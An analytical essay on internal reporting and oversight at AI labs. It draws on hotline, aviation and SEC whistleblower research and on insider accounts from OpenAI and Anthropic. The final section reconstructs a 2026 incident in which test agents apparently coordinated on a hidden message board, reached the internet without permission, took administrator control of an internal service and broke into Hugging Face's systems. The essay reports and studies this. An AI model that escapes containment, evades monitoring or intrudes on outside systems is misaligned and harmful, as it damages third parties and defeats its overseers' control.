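Sarbanes-Oxley also required listed American companies to give staff a confidential way to report accounting problems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems. The data included the kind of problem each report concerned, how much detail it contained, how often managers opened it and how the review ended, but not names or the text of the reports.

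Only 0.7 per cent of the reports concerned accounting, the subject the law was meant to address. About 55 per cent were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16 per cent about business integrity, 12 per cent about misuse of company assets and 8 per cent about workplace safety. An AI lab that opens a hotline for safety concerns should expect many complaints about managers, which are not a sign that the hotline has failed.

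Stubben and Welch then tested two explanations of why some companies receive more reports than others. If the number of reports mostly reflects how many problems a company has, the companies with the most reports should later face more lawsuits and fines. If it mostly reflects whether staff speak up and managers listen, those companies should face fewer, because they can fix problems before anybody sues.

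The researchers found that companies with busier internal hotlines had fewer and smaller lawsuits and fines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of their study, compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one busier than 84 per cent of the others. In the following year, the busier company had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. Companies with busier hotlines did not have more complaints made about them to regulators.

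A high number of staff reports can be a good sign. For example, a hypothetical Company A has 100 problems, and its staff report one in ten, so managers receive 10 reports and don't know about the other 90 problems. Company B has 60 problems, and its staff report half of them, so managers receive 30 reports and don't know about only 30 problems.

A director cannot tell from the number of reports alone which company they are running. If Company B receives 40 reports next year, the reason could be more problems or more trust. Asking staff in a survey whether they feel comfortable raising concerns would help, since a rise in trust should increase both the number of reports and the share of staff who say yes.

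Managers may also be looking for the wrong kind of report. A companion article, *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020), argues that second-hand reports helped companies avoid lawsuits and fines more than first-hand ones did. People tend to use first-hand reports for their own grievances, such as a broken thermostat, and second-hand ones for serious suspicions about a colleague. Reports with few details were also useful, often because the person wanted to know who would answer before saying more. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, found that managers were more likely to believe second-hand reports and act on them. At an AI lab, a second-hand report might come from a product engineer who heard over lunch that the evaluators skipped a test.

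Companies with busy hotlines also tend to be older and more profitable, so this doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes the researchers as finding that companies with rapid growth, weaker governance or weaker internal controls use their hotlines less. Good management could cause both busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch adjusted for differences they could measure, but good management is hard to measure. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it had an interest in the result, though there is no sign that it influenced the analysis.

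I still think one part of the finding is a warning for AI labs, because they are growing very fast, like the companies whose hotlines received few reports. A lab that receives three safety reports a year should find out why before treating the low number as a good sign.

### How aviation gets people to report near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit Mount Weather in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. The United pilots told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021).

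The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because the FAA recognised that people would not trust a system run by the body that punishes them. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA giving this reason.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and drone crews all send in reports, which can describe incidents or hazardous situations. In return, the FAA offers them some protection against fines and action on their licences. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide for flight instructors, notes that the FAA also promises not to use the reports against them. A pilot who has descended too early therefore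 has a personal interest in reporting it.

NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, explains that a safety analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the sender, but keeps the details of the incident. If the report points to a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it. NASA cannot order the repair itself. The system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month. Its 2.3 million reports so far have led to just over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The others are still useful because researchers and airlines can search NASA's database.

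These numbers measure activity. They don't show how many crashes were prevented or how common a hazard is. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, people often treat the data as statistically valid when it is not. If reports of confusing runway signs double, there may be more confusing signs, or pilots may be responding to a question in a recent newsletter.

The design deals with the two obstacles Sagan found in the American nuclear forces, blame and secrecy. AI labs could reduce the fear of blame on their own, by sending reports to someone with no say over promotions or releases, but sharing the lessons requires a neutral body that several labs trust. If one lab's model escaped its controls through a flaw in widely used software, the others would want to know within days. But keeping reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation. The United States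 has hundreds of thousands of pilots, while only about ten companies build the most capable models, so a competitor could often guess which company a report came from.

### Insiders who had already told the company

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether staff speak up. The SEC pays people whose information leads to large fines. The SEC (2022) found that about 60 per cent of those who received awards in the 2021 financial year were current or former insiders at the company concerned. Before going to the SEC, more than 75 per cent of these insiders had raised the problem internally or understood that their supervisor or the compliance staff already knew about it.

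The insiders in question made up only about 45 per cent of all award recipients (0.60 × 0.75), and some of them may have told nobody because they thought the boss knew. The summary people often give, that "three quarters of award recipients tried inside first", is therefore an overstatement. The SEC can also increase an award for someone who used the company's own channels, which gives people a reason to try them. The figure is also old, and JD Supra, a legal news site, notes that the SEC no longer publishes it.

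Even so, the figure suggests that at many of these companies somebody in a position to act already knew of the problem, or at least the insider believed so, and the insider still went to the regulator. Better detection would not have helped much in those cases. The figure cannot show how often internal reporting fails, though, because an employee whose company fixes the problem usually has no reason to call the SEC.

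### A false invoice and an unsafe model

The fraud figures probably overstate how many catastrophic risks staff reports would reveal, because fraud is easier to recognise and confirm. An accountant who finds an invoice from a company that does not exist knows that something is wrong, but an evaluator who wants two more weeks to test a model may be right or may be too cautious, and equally good evaluators may disagree. Fraud researchers can also check a tip against what investigators later found. If a lab ignores a warning about a catastrophe and none follows, nobody learns whether the warning was wrong or the lab was lucky.

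But much of what a lab needs to know about its own conduct is like the invoice, in that staff can report it without predicting the future. An engineer can see that a team skipped a test, that a safety report is dated earlier than the results in it, or that the company has not kept a public promise. Drift is harder for staff reports to detect, since people seldom report what they have come to think of as normal. In the invented lab where three teams start using models early, a recent hire is the most likely person to complain.

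Reporting also depends on trust. If a company punishes complaints, staff will not use its hotline even when the company most needs their reports. So a lab cannot use staff reports as a cheap replacement for internal audit. ACFE's figures support having both, because internal audit and employee tips together exposed about 39 per cent of the frauds, far more than either did alone.

### False alarms and extra procedure

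People who have run complaints lines will object that much of what they receive is useless. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives an extreme example. The commission received about 27,000 tips that year, and two people submitted about 12,000 of them. It also barred five people from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous claims for awards.

A lab's hotline would be less exposed to this, because it is open to a few thousand employees rather than the whole world and usually pays nothing. Rewards do not seem to have led to many weak cases either. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare, where employees can win large sums, than in other industries. This evidence is indirect because it concerns lawsuits rather than tips.

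The obvious measure of noise is the share of reports that investigators substantiate, meaning that they find enough evidence to confirm them, but a low share could be a sign of poor reports or of poor investigations. Inside a company, "unsubstantiated" can mean that the report was false, that the evidence had gone, or that the investigator gave up too early. The number of SEC awards doesn't show how many tips were right either. The SEC made awards to only 48 people in the 2025 financial year, compared with 27,000 tips, but awards usually concern tips from earlier years and require penalties of more than $1 million. In aviation, NASA wants to receive all reports, although only about one in 280 leads to an alert.

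On average, companies with more staff reports had fewer lawsuits, though Stubben and Welch list some reasonable concerns that managers have about hotlines. Employees who expect to lose their jobs may file a complaint to gain legal protection. Anonymous reports may replace conversations that would have solved the problem faster, and they leave a record that a court can demand.

The more serious objection is that procedure can take the place of safety work. A check can do harm, as NASA's high-pressure leak test did when it made damage to the shuttle's booster joints more common. A hotline can do harm by reassuring people. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment that tested such systems under mild and hesitant punishment, which the paper treats as usual in practice. It warns that a system can tie up substantial resources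 and create a false impression that a company follows its rules. Laboratory volunteers are in a very different position from engineers at an AI company, but it is easy to imagine a board that hears each quarter that the hotline is working and doesn't ask what managers did with the reports.

The time needed to handle staff complaints is probably manageable, although the work would fall on people a lab can hardly spare. Suppose a lab has eight evaluators and receives 30 complaints a year about their tests. If each complaint takes two evaluators away from their work for a day, the lab loses 60 working days, or a little over 3 per cent of the team's year. That seems worthwhile if even one or two of the complaints reveal a serious gap, but not if every complaint leads to a new form that the evaluators have to fill in before every later test.

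## What insiders at AI labs have reported

AI labs seldom publish what their staff report internally, so outsiders mostly learn what happens inside them from people who resigned, lost their jobs or talked to journalists. These accounts vary greatly in quality. The most useful ones describe a particular event, show that the person raised the matter with the company first, and are specific enough for the company to confirm or deny.

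### Aschenbrenner, Leike and the exit agreements

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on an OpenAI safety team, wrote an internal memo warning that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. He said on a podcast in June 2024 that colleagues and a few leaders mostly found the memo helpful, but that human resources gave him a formal warning because he also sent it to some board members after a serious security incident.

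OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company suspected him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information. They also noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous autumn, so office politics may have played a part. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also says the company told him that his security memo was the reason it fired him rather than warning him again. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Zvi points out in *OpenAI #8* that the detailed account is Aschenbrenner's own.

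Later reporting gives the memo some support. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the breach before Aschenbrenner joined, and it disputed his description of its security. Neither the report nor OpenAI's reply establishes why he lost his job.

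Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Sutskever had led a team that looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and the company had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week.

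Honest employees could disagree about the remark on shiny products, but the team's share of computing power can be measured. Unnamed staff told Fortune that month that the team had never received anything close to its promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. An auditor with access to the company's allocation records could have settled the matter quickly, while Leike still worked there.

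Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. AIWI puts the value of the shares he risked at about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. According to an online post that AIWI cites, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

When the story became public in May, Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI said it had never used this power, and it released former staff from their promise not to criticise the company. Whatever Altman knew, the allegation was right, and people could confirm it from the documents without having to interpret the company's culture.

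In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements with staff were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley raised the issue in a letter to Altman, saying he feared the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms.

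### The "Right to Warn" letter and two rushed tests

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop punishing staff who criticise them over risks, to let staff anonymously raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to accept public disclosure when other routes had failed. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

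The letter was frustrating as evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the group accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. The signatories could fairly answer that their agreements prevented them from giving any, but an outsider cannot tell whether they were withholding details or had few to give.

One specific claim that came out around the same time was true. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, in a version of Bing in India before the safety board had approved it. In a letter to Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, recount that Microsoft at first denied the test and changed its answer after a former OpenAI employee's account. The case shows why a company's first denial should carry limited weight. A compliance officer could also have found the skipped step without a whistleblower,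 by comparing the dates of the test and the approval.

A second claim about testing remains in dispute. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o, its new flagship model, to meet a May launch date, despite employees' objections to the schedule. According to Press Herald (2024), a spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both statements could be true, since the evaluators may have completed every test but had too little time to think about the results. Staff had evidently raised the problem internally first, so the company knew about the pressure and launched anyway.

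### The resignations of 2026

Most of the people who left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 had reasons that had little to do with broken safety rules. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter that warned, "The world is in peril." According to 10News, he also suggested that the company found it hard to let its values guide its actions. His position makes that complaint about conduct worth attention, but the letter identified no decision that went wrong, so Anthropic had nothing specific to investigate or deny.

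A researcher quit OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to manipulation. The company also fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed the coming release of erotic content. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Her objection may have had nothing to do with her dismissal, but her remaining colleagues could probably see only that one followed the other.

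That same week, OpenAI dissolved the seven-person team that had worked on keeping very advanced AI true to the company's mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and, according to Tech Brew (2026), described the team's research as "wrapping up". Critics count this as the loss of another safety team.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

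Coxon cited the race itself as evidence of recklessness, and that was already public. That summer both companies had also announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In the weeks after his posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan. This supports Coxon's opinion about the speed of development, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic follows its own rules.

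David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, criticized how the company works when he explained in The Atlantic in October why he had quit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method he considers unsuitable for more capable systems. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was not careful enough as it rushed from one launch to the next. He proposed copying nuclear power stations, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster.

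OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These steps may help, but Robinson complained about haste, and most of the reply is about models. His one concrete example, OpenAI's failure to contain its AI during testing, was accurate, though OpenAI had already admitted it.

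### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI fired three safety researchers at about the time Robinson left, and their case is the hardest to judge. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

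Much of the dispute concerns what researchers call monitorability. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can check it for signs of deception. Newer designs may do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to prevent that. On 1 September The Information published a story about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the worries it had caused. OpenAI presumably had not wanted this made public.

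Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they were the source of The Information's story and point out that it damaged their work. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew of his work with other companies. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

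*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons that the fired researchers say OpenAI gave them. Korbak says he was told in a meeting, with nothing in writing, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was the email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

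OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three fired safety researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the researchers' contributions to safety and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) found no outside review of either side's account and reports that OpenAI did not say which policies the researchers had broken when TechCrunch asked.

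Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives then wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which also cites earlier warnings from two employees about the monitoring of new models in tests.

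Anyone with access to the files could easily check several parts of the dispute. The IT department should have a record of Wang's request and its date. The executive should have her message about the email. Balesni's managers would know what he told them, and METR would know what Korbak sent. OpenAI could give this material to an independent lawyer without publishing any of it. Until someone does, outsiders have no good reason to be confident in either version.

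In the letter, the three also say that they acted within the company's working norms, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. If so, firing them for breaking unclear rules was unfair. But people also say "everybody worked this way" when departing from a rule has become normal. OpenAI may sincerely believe that casual sharing with outsiders had gone too far. In that case, its norms had drifted, and it would have done better to correct them with a written rule than by firing people. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

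They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to limit what outside assessors could see. OpenAI partly kept its promise, as the assessors' programme began in November, but its list of pre-approved employees is the kind of limit they feared.

### Six named and sixteen anonymous cases

A collection of cases should be more representative than individual stories. AIWI reviewed more than 70 AI whistleblowing cases and published 22 of them, six involving named people and sixteen anonymous. It relied on public sources such as news reports, company documents and congressional records. It invited the named people to comment but did not contact any of the companies.

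The six named cases are about more than frontier AI. Besides Kokotajlo, whose case AIWI groups with the other Right to Warn signatories, they are these:

- Frances Haugen, who released internal Facebook documents on the harm its products caused
- Jack Poulson, who spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China, and then resigned
- Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, and remains unemployed
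- Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures
- Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out, in AIWI's words, after executives blocked her research on the risks of AI

AIWI found that all six had tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed every time. The first finding agrees with the SEC's figures on people who had already told their employers. The second is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIWI chose which cases to publish, and a warning that achieved nothing is less likely to be well documented. AIWI is also inconsistent about effects, saying in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced several pieces of legislation and in another that the direct link is unknown.

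The sixteen anonymous cases all reached the public through journalists, and the examples AIWI gives run from March 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of them and xAI for five. This may be because those two companies have more problems, because more reporters call their staff, or because their employees are more willing to answer.

Some of these anonymous reports are more specific than the resignation letters. In April 2025, staff told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and that testers had examined earlier versions than those released. They said testers of an earlier model had found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster. An auditor could compare the version numbers and dates of the tested and released models, then ask the testers what they would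 have done with two more weeks.

Meta's lawyers and chief ethicist approved a 200-page document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. More than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's Grok model had produced sexual images of children, and AIWI notes that xAI sent no reports in 2024 to the American clearing house for such material. AIWI also cites the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic remove restrictions from a contract, but this is an example of pressure from a customer and doesn't show that the company did anything wrong.

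AIWI concludes that in each anonymous case internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. It never asked the companies, so this conclusion is best treated as the insiders' view. A company might have investigated a complaint properly without telling the person who made it and later called a journalist.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Insiders with complaints are more likely to speak publicly than satisfied ones, just as diners are more likely to review a terrible meal than a decent one. An engineer who thinks the evaluators have enough time doesn't resign over it or write an essay for The Atlantic. Twenty angry accounts from a company with thousands of employees therefore show almost nothing about how many others agree.

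A petition is slightly better evidence than resignations, because signing is easier than quitting. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed one in favour of "pacing the frontier", meaning slower and more deliberate development. So the worry about speed extended well beyond the people who left. But the petition was about the industry, and it does not show what the signers think of OpenAI's own procedures.

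Departures are another clue, and they don't depend on who is willing to talk. Fortune (2024) reported in August that about half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. Kokotajlo suspected that many of them shared his view that the company was not ready for what it was building, though he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about those risks. OpenAI did not comment. To interpret the number, a director would need to know how many people left other teams in the same months and how many safety researchers had better offers. Leike and another senior figure, John Schulman, both moved to Anthropic. OpenAI has the figures needed for this comparison, but outsiders don't.

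Former employees also have interests. Some work for rivals, and three of AIWI's six named people founded organisations that campaign on AI. These are reasons to treat their accounts with care, though working for a rival does not make a claim about a date or a contract false. Current employees who own shares have the opposite interest. Kokotajlo spoke when silence was worth about $2 million to him, so it is hard to believe he did it for personal gain.

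Contracts bias insiders' accounts in a less obvious way. Someone who has signed a strict agreement can safely say that "safety is not the priority" but not which manager cancelled which test, or when. Their account therefore lacks the details others would need to check it, and companies can then complain that their critics are vague.

The last problem is that several of the best-known critics object to the whole industry. Fortune (2025) reported that when Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, he said the labs were stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", in which even a responsible developer has to speed up because others may cut corners. Coxon's argument is similar. If they are right, a lab could follow all its rules, treat its staff well and still help to cause a disaster. An internal auditor can't do much about that. The proper answer would come from governments or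 an agreement between companies.

The table sorts the cases by whether they contained something that an auditor with access to company records could have confirmed or ruled out.

| Case | Checkable claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Leavers could lose shares if they refused to sign | Confirmed; OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Test of GPT-4 in Bing | The test began before the safety board approved it | Microsoft denied it, then admitted it |
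| Leike | His team did not get the computing power it needed | Unnamed colleagues agreed |
| GPT-4o launch | Testers had too little time | OpenAI denied cutting corners |
| Aschenbrenner | His memo to the board contributed to his dismissal | OpenAI denies it |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | They kept to the rules and norms of the time | OpenAI denies it |
| Robinson | OpenAI failed to contain its AI in tests | True, and already public |
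| Sharma | None | – |
| Coxon | None about his employer's own rules | – |

The companies ended up confirming the two narrowest claims. Both concerned documented facts, so confirming them didn't require anyone to decide whether OpenAI had a good safety culture. The broad complaints may be just as true, and Robinson's, for example, fits what OpenAI admitted about its testing. But a lab that wants to learn from insiders should encourage narrow claims by asking people who leave which rule they saw someone skip and where it was recorded.

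### When a search for concerns becomes a search for leaks

One objection to asking a lab to examine itself more closely is that employees may experience this as spying. A company can read employees' messages to find out whether they are worried, but it will also see who has been talking to a reporter.

AIWI's anonymous cases include a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. According to the report, when a leaked story appeared in the press, the team used the tool to work out which employees had had access to the information in it. Constantin writes that OpenAI also reportedly checked the personal phones of Korbak, Wang and Balesni and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.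 Disappearing messages are a sensible way to protect a private conversation, but they also destroy the evidence that would show whether it was innocent.

Labs have good reasons to look for leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. A stolen model could end up with people who remove all its safeguards. Aschenbrenner himself had urged OpenAI to protect its secrets better, and a company that took his advice would probably watch its staff more closely, including those who share documents with outside researchers.

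Labs can use largely the same tools to search for safety concerns and for the source of a leak. Suppose a lab has an AI system read a month of internal messages. To find safety concerns, the system would look for remarks such as "we never ran the last test" and report how often they occurred and on which projects, and it could delete the names first. It would need the names to investigate a leak, because it would compare the messages with a newspaper article and produce a list of people. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development logs could in principle serve either purpose.

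A search for concerns and a search for leaks also find the same people. Safety researchers see the most alarming results, complain about them more than others do and often talk to outside experts as part of their work. This makes them the best source of concerns, but it also makes them look like the main suspects when a lab searches for leaks.

Even an accurate leak detector would mostly flag innocent staff. In a lab with 5,000 employees and one leaker, a tool that always catches the leaker but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will produce 51 names, 50 of them innocent. Investigators who understand this will treat the list as a place to start, but the 50 people may still spend a week explaining their private messages, and their friends at work will hear about it.

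Once a company searches Slack for leaks, the safest choice for an employee who notices a skipped test is not to mention it in writing, because they can't see which search the company is running or how it might use the results later. Employees then leave their concerns out of the messages that a second team searches for safety problems, even if the two teams never share a file. The FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports to avoid much the same problem.

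It is uncertain how afraid OpenAI's staff are to speak. The claim that they are now afraid comes from three people the company had just fired, and OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. If the company surveyed its staff, a low response rate from the safety teams might be more informative than the average score.

A lab could reduce the damage by keeping the two searches apart. The people who handle concerns could store them on a system that security investigators cannot search. The lab could require investigators to get written approval before reading anyone's messages, from a lawyer who doesn't report to an executive embarrassed by the leaked story. It could publish how many employees' messages it searches each year. It could also give staff a list of outside organisations they may talk to and the kinds of information they may share, so that an ordinary conversation with an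 evaluator doesn't look like wrongdoing.

No separation between whistleblowing and theft will be perfect. A thief can claim to be a whistleblower, and an honest whistleblower may reveal a real trade secret by mistake. In such cases someone, preferably from outside the company, will have to examine the whistleblowing claim and the possible leak together.

An auditor could examine many of a lab's internal practices without reading anyone's messages. Checking the claims in the table about computing power, the Bing test and the GPT-4o launch would mainly require allocation records, approval dates and test schedules. An auditor could have discovered OpenAI's exit agreements by asking human resources for a blank copy of the form.

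## What the incidents of 2026 show about missed internal warnings

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since published a timeline of what its staff noticed and what they did about it. Outsiders rarely see in such detail how an AI lab handles a warning.

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on 26 August 2026. By then, fifteen American states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI therefore had good reason to word its account carefully, but the dates mostly embarrass the company, which makes them easier to believe.

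### Eight weeks of warnings

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed odd behavior in its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. An agent was exchanging messages with others on an improvised message board, although they were supposed to work separately. Some agents had also reached the internet without permission. OpenAI did not say in its account which team noticed this or whom it told.

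A month later, on 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to agents taking a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were using the message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents were so active that an internal software service broke down. The next day, responders found signs of an intruder with administrator-level control over it. They took the service offline, fixed the vulnerability they had found and, on 6 July, reported it to the software's maker. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

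OpenAI writes that the leaders of the July response were unaware of the message board and of the significance of what the agents were doing on it. Yet the staff on call had found the board eight days earlier. This is probably the most revealing detail in the account, because the company already had the information its leaders lacked. The broken service resembles the "decoy" problems that Turner found before disasters. It was urgent and easy to understand, and fixing it felt like solving the problem.

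OpenAI dates the start of the intrusion to 8 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

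On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate activity inside its own network. The investigators found some Hugging Face login credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026). OpenAI began containing its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

Some OpenAI staff may have seen another early sign. Fortune (2026) reported in September that AI agents had also been leaving messages on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who found this think OpenAI employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at the company considered the behaviour serious enough to stop, and OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose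 it. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the visitors could have had another reason to be there.

### What the delays measure

The dates give three different delays.

| From | To | Days | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting by staff, about 26 May | First containment, 20 July | 55 | How long it took for something staff had seen to lead to effective action |
| Security alert, 27 June | First containment, 20 July | 23 | How long the agents kept running after staff had investigated and let the test continue |
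| Start of the intrusion, 8 July | Detection, 19 July | 11 | How long the monitoring took to pick up new activity |

The 55-day delay is the most informative about the organisation. The intrusion had not yet begun during the first 43 days, so OpenAI could have prevented it by acting on what its staff had already seen. Faster detection of the intrusion could have saved time only in the last 12 days.

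The 43 days also roughly indicate how often a lab would need to examine its own practices. A quarterly audit, on a date unrelated to events, would have had a 47 per cent chance of falling within that period (43 out of 91 days). A monthly review of unusual events would have fallen within it at least once, though the reviewers would still have needed to hear about the message board and ask why nobody had acted. A yearly check, like the one OpenAI promises for its governance framework, would probably have come too late.

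The 11-day figure overstates how well OpenAI's monitoring worked. The monitoring never identified the attack on Hugging Face by itself. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and staff linked it to the break-in only through the credentials and the conversation with Hugging Face. The 20 July date is also too favorable, because OpenAI did not find and shut down the last related version of the main model until 29 July.

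Hindsight makes all these delays look worse. OpenAI runs many agents at once, and outsiders do not know how many other alerts its staff dismissed in June. The advice on 27 June looks more reasonable if they dismissed 500 alerts and only one mattered than if they dismissed five. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so an alert about hacking was easy to dismiss. Even after the incident, some commentators thought the models had done what OpenAI asked of them, although several people at the company told The Information that the incident had shocked and unsettled them.

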